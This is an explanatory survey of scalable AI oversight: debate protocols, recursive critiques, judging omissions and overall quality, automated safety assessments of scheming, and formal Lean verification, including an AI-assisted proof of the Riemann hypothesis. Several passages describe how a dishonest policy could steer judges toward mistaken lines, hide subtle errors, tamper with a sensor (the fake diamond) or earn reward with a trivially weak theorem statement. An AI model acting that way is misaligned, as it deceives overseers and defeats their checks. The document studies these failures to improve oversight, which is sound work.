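If the argument is small enough, the debaters can go through all of it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has one system write out its reasoning in full while the other looks for a wrong step. The honest side needs only a polynomial amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. For a deterministic procedure that takes *T* steps and uses *S* units of memory, the honest side's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T* and the judge's computing to *S* log *T*. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the procedure is. The paper's motivating example is a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. To supply one training label, an expert needs to read only a fixed number of the contract's sentences.

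These theorems treat human judgement as an "oracle", a black box that answers questions without revealing how. This is more realistic than assuming that someone can write judgement down as a program. However, the classic methods in complexity theory that let a weak checker verify the work of one powerful, untrusted system don't work in general when that work depends on an oracle. Adding a second system that competes with the first lets the checker verify such work again.

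Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the cost to the judge more finely. Their "debate query complexity" is the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. Suppose the reasoning consists of *s* elementary logical operations, each with two inputs. One debater writes down the result of every operation, and the other names one that is wrong. The judge reads the name, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the result and its two inputs, for a total of

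log₂ *s* + 3.

For a million operations, this is 23 bits. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, no method can use fewer than log₂ *n* bits. For a question of a million bits, they estimate that the judge needs about 20 bits, whatever the problem's complexity. This is slightly too low, because 20 is the minimum, and their own formula gives 43 for reasoning with a trillion operations. Still, most of those bits only tell the judge where to look.

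Debate reduces the judge's work, not the debaters'. The 2026 proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is not known whether the judge's work would still grow only logarithmically if that power were limited. The 2023 method works with limited debaters, but someone has to produce the entire argument in a form that humans could check. If every claim rests on ten others for ten levels, the argument ends in ten billion claims. A policy that reaches a conclusion quickly may still be unable to write out all those claims.

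### Estimating where a fault might be

The other case is an argument that a few flaws cannot overturn. For such arguments, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the critic's task. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of looking for the false one. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and at the last level a human decides.

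Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover knows no more than the estimator, so it can't profitably dispute any of these figures. Under the old rules, the prover could win in this situation because neither side could identify the false subclaim.

A dishonest estimator could try the same thing against a sound argument. It could give each of ten true subclaims a 10% chance of being false and arrange its probabilities so that exactly one is always false, which makes the conclusion certain to fail. An honest prover could point to an error of only 10 percentage points in any subclaim, although the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion. The protocol therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable at a given step if, for every ε and every way in which errors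 in the subclaims might be correlated,

if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

If the conclusion depends on all ten subclaims, one failure overturns it, so ρ is 10. If it requires only a majority to be true and two thirds are, overturning it requires a quarter of the true subclaims to fail, so ρ is 4 however many subclaims there are.

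Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim. They also prove that, for any dishonest prover, some estimator can limit its average reward using a comparable amount of computing. This second result does not require stability, so the protocol rejects unstable arguments, including correct ones, rather than accept false ones. The protocol therefore addresses obfuscation only for claims that have a stable argument.

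"Comparable" is also loose, because the bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion when *q* is 10. The proof constructs the estimator using the correct answers, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists but doesn't give developers a way to find it. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability by conditional probabilities. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and the corrected paper of July 2026 lists them as co-authors.

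The same three, with Brown-Cohen, then found a simpler protocol. In Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the prover states an answer to each subclaim, and the critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive, which wins at once, or picks a subclaim at random, with the odds weighted by how much each matters. If the prover is wrong about the main claim, the critic has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a subclaim that the prover is also wrong about. Over *d* levels, the chance of ending at an error is at least

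1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

With ρ = 4, a three-level argument in which each claim is decided by a majority of 99 subclaims has 970,299 claims at the bottom. But a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion, and about 290 runs catch it with 99% probability. Each run ends in one human judgement. The guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does.

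Li and colleagues also prove that this is close to the best possible. If every step of an argument has sensitivity ρ, any method that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> checks, including both the critic's and the judge's. When a proof is repeatedly halved, both halves have to be right, so ρ is 2 and 2<sup>*d*</sup> is the number of lines. A critic who has no idea where the gap is can therefore do no better, in order of magnitude, than check every line. The 2025 paper suggests that debaters could give such mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker and use debate for less exact ones.

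A similar condition applies without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They show that a judge can verify a single system's work with roughly 1/ε spot checks if the result would still hold when a small fraction ε of the human answers were wrong. They suggest making tasks robust in this sense by rephrasing questions or asking several people, though that would not remove misconceptions those people share.

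### What the theorems assume about people and training

All these results assume that the judge is right about the small step at the end. One such step can decide a debate, so the judge's mistakes do not accumulate as they would over thousands of lines, but the debaters influence which step it is. A judge who is right about 99.9% of the lines in the 4,096-line proof would still misjudge about four. A dishonest assistant can steer the dispute toward a sound line that the judge would reject, and a policy trained against the judge can learn to hide its gaps in lines the judge would wrongly accept. The results therefore depend on the judge's accuracy on the worst lines rather than the judge's average accuracy. Irving and colleagues worry especially about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. Their possible remedies include panels of judges,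 better instructions, and knowing which questions people cannot judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports Irving and Askell's idea that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

The theorems also assume a known rule for judging the whole from the small steps, such as "if both halves are right, the proof is right". In the human experiments, dishonest debaters sometimes made claims that were each true but misleading together. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by letting the debaters dispute whether the claims supported the answer. There may be no simple rule for settling that dispute, particularly when the judge has to weigh the claims as evidence.

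Finally, the guarantees apply to players who play optimally or nearly so, and developers have to train models to reach that level. Irving and colleagues mention that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against lies, and then lose to a liar. A strategy that is best against every opponent, as in the protocol of Li and colleagues, should be easier to learn than one that depends on a particular opponent. If two copies of one model share a false belief, the judge will see no dispute about it.

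### Critiques of critiques

Experiments can test whether people find the later stages of a dispute easier to judge. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, hypothesize that criticising a critique is easier than writing one, and that this holds at each further level. In their procedure, a critic reads two answers to a question, comments on them and gives an answer of its own. The next critic reads two such critiques as well as the original answers, and so on.

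They first tested this with 32 graduates on multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations, with 64 questions in each of five subjects. Accuracy in mathematics rose from 66.3% for people who answered directly to 82.5% for critics, 90.6% for critics of critiques and 93.8% at the third level. In English it rose from 49.1% to 67.2% over the same range, while the average time fell from 18 minutes to 14. Later critics benefit from more people's work, so they should be compared with a vote among people who together spent about as much effort. A majority vote of seven direct answers scored 85.9% in mathematics and 57.0% in English, well below the third level. In the civil service examination, however, critics of critiques scored 85.9% and a vote among first-level critics scored 84.9%, a difference of less than one question.

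The researchers then had two Qwen models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, write the answers and critiques, and asked the same people to judge them. They chose harder questions, on which the models did better than the people, and removed any that a model always or never got right.

| Task and model | People alone | Model alone | People judging answers | People judging critiques | People judging critiques of critiques |
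|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 43.8% | 46.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who read the models' work did much better than people alone, but they could have gotten most of that improvement by copying a model's answer. More impressively, they did better than the model output they were judging in 10 of the 12 comparisons that Wen, Lou and colleagues report. The results give little support to the claim that judging keeps getting easier as critiques get deeper. Accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four settings, and at the level before it in the fourth. Each fall was only one to three questions, which is too few to show that deeper critiques do harm.

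Models mostly gained little from criticising their own critiques. On difficult questions, when both answers under review were wrong, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time, and a Gemma model did so 13.6% of the time. When only one of the two answers was wrong, Qwen succeeded 55.5% of the time and Gemma 42.3%.

The tasks were superhuman only in that the models beat these participants. Every question had a known answer that plenty of people could have given. Nobody had trained the models to get false answers past the judge, and the critics had no incentive to mislead. The procedure also doesn't force the dispute to become narrower, which is what makes halving a proof work. Each critic reads everything that came before, and a critique of the carbon tax in a climate plan might lead to a critique of the forecast behind it, and then to one of the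 forecast's assumptions, without reaching a question the judge can settle.

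## Omissions, overall quality and distant consequences

Repeatedly halving a disputed proof can locate a gap because the gap must be in one half or the other. Some serious faults can't be found this way because they aren't in any one part of the text. A report may leave out the one study that matters, a program may be poor work even though every function runs correctly, and a plan may do its damage decades after someone carries it out. An assistant that only marks mistakes in the text will miss these faults. To reveal them, it would have to produce some other kind of output that the judge has a way to check.

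### What the output leaves out

Suppose a hospital asks a policy to review the evidence on a new blood thinner. The policy summarises eighty trials accurately but omits another, in which patients with weak kidneys suffered more fatal bleeding. Every sentence in the review is true, so an assistant that checks each sentence against its source finds nothing wrong. To expose the omission, the assistant would have to find the missing trial and explain why it belongs in the review. A doctor could then confirm the critique in minutes by searching the review for the trial and reading the trial's results.

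An omission can therefore be a verifiable flaw. This one is easy to confirm because anyone can look up the missing document and the doctor already agrees that fatal bleeding matters. Suppose instead that an assistant objects that a climate plan ignores how farmers would respond to higher fuel prices. The judge can see that the plan doesn't mention farmers, but would have to do the analysis that the policy left out to tell whether including them would change the conclusion.

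Checking that nothing is missing is even harder. A reviewer can check every line of a thousand-line program for errors, but there is no complete list of what the program might have contained, and an assistant can always suggest something more. If it suggests 200 additions to the drug review and the doctor needs ten minutes to consider each, considering them all will take about 33 hours. If only three matter, the hospital may decide that the help isn't worth the doctor's time, even though nothing the assistant wrote was false.

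Many professions use checklists to make omissions easier to notice. If a drug review must have a section on patients with weak kidneys, a reviewer who leaves out that topic leaves an empty section that anyone can see. But checklists are based on what has gone wrong before, so they help least with new kinds of work.

Some omissions are invisible in the finished work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and access to specialised chips for its experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The agent planned to try three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but it got some positive results from the first and stopped after five hours without pursuing the other two. An assistant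 that read only the resulting paper would have seen no sign that the agent had cut its plan short. An assistant that read the plan and the logs could have reported the omission, and a person could have confirmed it by comparing the two.

### Work that passes every test and is still not good enough

Volunteers who maintain open-source software judge whole pieces of work every day, when they decide whether to merge a proposed change, called a pull request (PR), into a project. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared such decisions with automatic test results in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The tests came from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems with tests for the solutions. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

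Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They accepted 68% of these. With that rate as the baseline, they would have merged only about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and an assistant can point to faults of that kind. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. An assistant can point to a clumsy line, but one such line is rarely a reason to reject a change. It would have to argue that the code as a whole is not worth maintaining, and the judge could confirm that only by forming the same overall opinion.

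These results may understate what models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models could not revise their work after feedback, as human programmers usually do. The 68% figure also gives some reason to doubt the judges' reliability. Experienced maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written changes they reviewed in METR's sample, even though the projects had once accepted all of them and the changes averaged only about 17 lines.

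A later benchmark, FrontierCode, tries to make judgements of overall quality checkable. According to the company Hyrax (2026), more than twenty maintainers from 36 projects turned their standards into explicit criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. On the hardest tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. That score is weak evidence about the gap that METR measured, because the tasks are different and much harder. Replacing an overall impression with criteria that others can check takes an expert a working week per task, and the expert must already know what good work looks like.

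The two papers that the agents wrote for Kirgis and colleagues were also poor overall. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, debugged their own equipment and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference and rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Some complaints were about a specific step. One agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Other complaints were about the work as a whole: the choice of data and experiments seemed unprincipled, the writing made it hard to tell what mattered, and the work added little to earlier research.

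Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. However, a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failings. Anonymous reviewers would not necessarily have been more reliable. Kirgis and colleagues recall that when NeurIPS, a major AI conference, sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

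### Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks

Judgements of a whole body of work matter most when they decide whether a powerful AI system is safe to release. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to research the safety of the next. The research leads to an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal of its own. If the probability is high enough, developers deploy the system, which then helps to assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues set aside sabotage by the agents and argue that they could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

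The argument depends on how easily people can judge different kinds of task. A "crisp" task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A "fuzzy" task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Few people could define exactly what counts as a picture of a bus, but almost anyone can recognise one. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement is systematically wrong, so asking more people does not help. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, although they had no good evidence for it.

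Safety research involves many such tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't responsibly give a dangerous system the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it does. Instead, they measure stand-ins, such as how honestly the system answers test questions, and then judge how well the results predict its behaviour when the stakes are high. That judgement can be wrong even if the tests were sound and the results were reported correctly.

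Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in AI-written research to be harder to catch than mistakes in human research, partly because developers train the agents to win reviewers' approval. Such training removes mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they overlook. Suppose a batch of papers contains 80 obvious mistakes and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 in total. If training then removes 90% of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones, 28 mistakes remain, and reviewers catch about nine. The research has improved, and the number of mistakes that reviewers miss has fallen from 26 to 19. But reviewers now catch a third of the mistakes instead of three quarters, so they will trust approved work too much if they assume they still catch mistakes at the earlier rate. The outcome is worse if training also teaches the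 agents to make new subtle mistakes.

Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the model under test can tell what the test is for. Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry. As agents begin to invent their own measures of safety, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that tries to improve on it. Some arguments for a system's safety may rely on concepts that humans do not have.

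The paper gives examples for several of these claims but does not measure how many undetected mistakes AI-written research contains compared with human research. Science can also correct bad judgement through further testing. For example, the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity eventually led physicists to give up the aether. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety research cannot rely on this, because an over-optimistic assessment may lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. Their argument seems right for the final decision to deploy, but it applies less to the many smaller studies behind that decision, since later experiments can expose mistakes in those studies while the system is still confined.

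### Correct findings, combined wrongly

An assessment can be wrong even if every study it relies on is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers, each of which gives some evidence that the next system is not scheming. If the papers are independent, their combined evidence implies that scheming is very unlikely. But all ten may rely on the same assumption, such as a particular theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do, and they would all fail if that assumption were false.

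The paper gives no figures for this case, but invented ones show how much is at stake. Suppose that the odds of misalignment are even before anyone reads the papers, and that each paper triples the odds that the system is safe. If the papers are independent, ten of them raise those odds to 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, to one. The risk is then about 1 in 59,000. Now suppose that a 10% chance remains that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers say nothing and the odds are still even. The risk is

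0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/59,050 ≈ 0.05,

or 5%, which is about 3,000 times as high. More papers of the same kind hardly help:

| Favourable papers | Risk if the papers are independent | Risk if a 10% chance remains that they say nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 27.5% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 5.0% |

A long run of favourable results doesn't reduce the 10% either. If the papers would have had favourable results whenever the assumption was false, ten in a row are a reason to suspect the assumption somewhat more.

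An assistant could usefully point out that all ten papers rely on the same theory, and a person can confirm this by reading them. The person can't easily confirm how likely the theory is to be false, yet the verdict depends almost entirely on that probability. The risk is roughly half the probability, so a 1% chance that the theory is false gives a risk of 0.5%, and a 30% chance gives 15%. Experts who agree about every experiment may still disagree about whether 1% or 30% is closer to the truth.

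Other connections are harder even to notice. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. For example, suppose you toss two fair coins and record how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they matched. Knowing one of these facts doesn't help you guess either of the others, but you can work out the third from any two. An assistant that compared papers only in pairs would miss this kind of connection.

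Breaking the assessment into narrower disputes, as in debate, helps only if someone can combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing procedure has a satisfactory rule for combining many uncertain findings whose errors are linked. A judge who asks an agent to choose a few of the most important papers has fewer findings to combine, but must trust the agent's choice.

Another proposal is to have an agent carry out a few new studies that capture what a large body of research has found. Developers would score the new studies by how well another agent, given only those studies, could predict the conclusions of the originals. People could then read all of the new studies. However, if the original conclusions all depend on a false theory, the new studies could score well by depending on it too.

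### Harm that appears only later

Suppose a city asks a policy to protect a low-lying district from floods. The policy designs a river wall, and its engineering and budget are sound. Once the wall is up, people feel safe and build thousands of houses behind it. Thirty years later an exceptional flood comes over the wall and does far more damage than it would have to empty fields.

To expose this fault in advance, an assistant would have to make a forecast. It might predict that 20,000 people will move into the district and that there is a one in four chance of a flood higher than the wall within their lifetimes. The judge can check some of the evidence, such as the height of past floods and what happened in cities that built similar walls, but nobody can yet confirm how many people will move in. A judge who accepts the forecast is relying on the assistant's skill, or on a sense that it is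 plausible.

Developers who train a policy to make such plans can reward it by foresight, where a judge scores each plan when the policy submits it, based on what the judge expects to happen. They can also reward it by outcomes, which means carrying out the plan, waiting, and scoring what happened.

A judge who scores plans by their outcomes doesn't need to understand why they work, which is a great advantage. AlphaGo's 37th move looked wrong to experts, and a judge who scored moves by how good they looked in advance would have discouraged it. But a single score for the river wall would take thirty years, by which time the damage would be done, and training needs thousands of scores. Luck also makes outcomes hard to interpret. If good plans succeed 70% of the time and bad ones 50%, it takes about ninety plans of each kind to tell them apart with reasonable confidence, and that is more river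 walls than most cities would build.

Rewarding outcomes can also be dangerous because it favours any plan that makes the measured result look good, including one that works by means nobody would have approved beforehand, such as putting a fake diamond in front of the SmartVault's camera. Judging plans by foresight gives the policy less reason to try this, since it gets no reward for a plan that the judge finds alarming or can't follow. But the policy also gets no reward for good plans that the judge can't understand, and it can learn to write plans that merely sound as if they will succeed. When the possible harm is irreversible, outcomes come too late to prevent it, so the decision has to rest on foresight, however poor.

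Watching for early signs of the outcome is a compromise. The city could count building permits in the district two years after finishing the wall, and stop issuing them if there are too many. But this again requires foresight, because someone must already have thought of the danger and know which sign to watch.

Another compromise, which Bowkis and colleagues suggest, is to test agents on research that people finished too recently for the agents to have learned about it. The answers are known, so nobody has to wait for them, and a bad forecast does no harm. However, finished projects cover only what people have tried, and a superhuman policy may propose plans that resemble none of them.

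### Lists, comparisons and forecasts from assistants

A defender of assistants can grant all of these examples but reply that a critique need not point to a specific line. A judge can ask the same model that reviews code to list what a report leaves out, compare two complete drafts, or forecast a plan's effects. Models are trained on far more text than any judge has read, so they may be able to identify more missing studies and more cities with river walls. Researchers have begun to test each of these abilities, mostly on research papers and proposals.

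As reviewers, models seem best at listing faults. In the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that human graders later made. For example, the grader of the paper on personas complained that its author had apparently hand-picked the traits it studied, and an AI reviewer had called the same traits "the friendliest possible case". But the reviews mixed the most damning faults with many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight, adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the research. A human judge who received such a list would still have to work out which faults mattered, which is much of the difficulty in judging overall quality.

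One of the AI reviewers, a copy of the agent's own model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues think such reviews might be able to tell good research from bad, but say they cannot be sure, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* gives a reason to doubt that they can. An automated reviewer gave accepted papers an average score of 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a difference of 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers. The comparison somewhat favors the human reviewers, since conferences accept papers largely on the basis of their scores, but 0.25 points is still a small difference.

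*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested comparisons of whole proposals more directly. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 model-written research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and scored the proposals again. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researcher in 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher in 77%. The other models matched the researcher in about 41% of pairs or more, and none was clearly better than chance. They included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

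With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so the ranking of models means little. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, but its overall score implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, even though their instructions included the researchers' own guidance not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it spent more effort on reasoning, so part of the gap may be easy to close.

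Before discussion, researchers' preferences in *TASTE* matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement reached 68% only after discussion and only for judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident, and the estimate of 77% applies to pairs with a large difference in score. One reader objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for each set of fifteen proposals, or six minutes per proposal, followed by an hour of discussion. More time might bring experts closer to agreement, but much of their disagreement may be about which kinds of research work, in which case more reading would not resolve it.

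METR's latest results support the same conclusion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers tasks that require judgement as well as long programming tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, while the length of the tasks they can complete continued to grow exponentially. If this pattern lasts, the policy's work will become longer and more complex faster than an assistant learns to judge it as a whole.

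There is less evidence about forecasts. An early study, *TastyBench*, asked models to predict from summaries which of two papers would gather citations faster, and found them quite bad at it. The researchers suspect that citations are a poor measure of a paper's worth. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025, had them write over 90,000 proposals, and compared these with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals covered the fields' topics but rarely included the specific approaches researchers went on to use. Experts who did not know which proposals came from models rated the models' proposals closest to the real papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

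That last result is what one would expect if models learn to look competent before they learn what will work. But the real papers had an advantage, because failed projects often go unpublished. The experts' ratings were also forecasts, since nobody carried out the models' proposals, and some of the proposals may have been better than they seemed.

Agreement with experts is a reasonable standard while models judge less well than experts do. But a model that disagreed with the researchers on a quarter of the pairs in *TASTE* would get the same score whether it had poor judgement or had noticed weaknesses that the researchers missed.

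## Replacing judgement with proofs, tests and experiments

When a model and an expert disagree about a research proposal, somebody has to judge which of them is right, but some work can be checked in other ways. A computer can check a proof, a programmer can run a program on cases with known answers, and a laboratory can try out a method and measure what it does. The verdict then depends much less on how well the judge understands the work, so it need not get worse as the policy gets better. People still have to trust the checking program, the definitions and the statement of the theorem for a proof, the choice of cases for a test, and the measure and setting for an experiment.

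### What a proof checker checks

A formal proof spells out every step, down to the axioms of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, so that a computer can check it. Mathematicians mostly write such proofs in Lean, a programming language whose kernel, a small central program, checks each step regardless of where it came from. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does no harm if a language model makes up nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects anything invalid and the model has to try again.

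Writing formal proofs used to take too long for them to help much with evaluation. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took some 20 years of human labour and ran to about 500,000 lines. Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

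The kernel checks only that a formal proof establishes the theorem's statement. People have to make sure that the statement means what they think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but a careless author might write that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. Lean would compile this statement even though it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

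Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would discover this mistake, since a false statement has no valid proof. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the author notices the problem with zero and adds a condition that *a* is positive, but types *a* < 0 instead of *a* > 0. No natural number is less than zero, so the theorem now applies to no numbers, and a one-line proof will pass. If a policy writes its own statements and earns a reward whenever a proof passes, training will favour weak statements. An and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary prose, when their models altered a problem and correctly proved the wrong theorem.

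### Seventeen million lines that nobody read

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in number theory until 20 November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no accompanying paper. Alpöge said in his announcement that a written version ran past 250,000 pages, and that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. Reading the Lean code at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months, and even Alpöge could not vouch for the proof by having read it.

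What people did have to read was very short. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, written ζ, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the formal statement, which in ordinary notation is:

for every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

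The hypothesis leaves aside the negative even numbers, which mathematicians have long known to be zeros. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is needed because ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. A reader must also trust that the symbol ζ in Lean stands for the right function. These definitions come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which has more than 700 contributors. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote them for this purpose.

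Eight days before the release, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, answers all four:

- **Is the formal statement the right one?** Experts in Lean and number theory had already gone over Mathlib's version carefully.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
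- **Does it prove that statement?** Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it, which rules out the possibility that the release had quietly redefined a term.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several other checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

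A Lean file can declare any statement to be an axiom, including the theorem it is supposed to prove, so it also matters which axioms a proof uses. Sutherland confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

Several checkers are used because the kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Lean's kernel had one that could have let a false proof through, and its creator published an account of it in August 2026. A policy trained on whether the kernel accepts its proofs might stumble on another. But a false proof would have to get past every checker, and two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem so long as set theory is consistent. This is much better than having two language models review each other, because their training gives them many of the same blind spots. A checker is also small enough for people to study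 in full.

The result is close to ideal for keeping pace, because the checkers would have been just as accurate if Claude had been ten times more capable. Computing time was not an obstacle either, since con-leche checked the whole proof in under four minutes on a large machine. Another checker, lean4lean, did not finish checking five of the 175,187 files because they exceeded its default step limit, but it accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

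On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter, with identical theorem statements. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels had accepted it by the next day. A determined team could read 76,000 lines, but because the kernels had checked the proof, nobody had to read it to know that the theorem was true.

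The release also proves a generalised form of the hypothesis, for a family of functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions, which Mathlib had no ready-made statement for. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, by pengowray, shows that two files contain everything the release claims and the other 175,185 contain the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* removes one clause at a time from the twenty-odd lines of the claim to see which cases each clause excludes. Two of the new statements would be false with "≤" in place of "<", because they would then cover genuine zeros whose real part is 0 instead of 1/2. There is a whole column of these zeros in one statement and a single one, at *s* = 0, in the other.

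### Knowing that a proof is right without understanding it

None of this explains the proof. Rubinstein has written a 265-page working guide to it, with help from three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others without proving any of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that he believes results verified in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he has not convinced himself of them by studying the argument.

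Friedman has a point, since most people who accept the Riemann hypothesis today rely on what a few dozen others did with large computers. But this authority is unusual because anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can download the proof and repeat the check without knowing any number theory. That is enough to judge whether the theorem is true, but judging whether the new ideas will be useful elsewhere requires understanding them.

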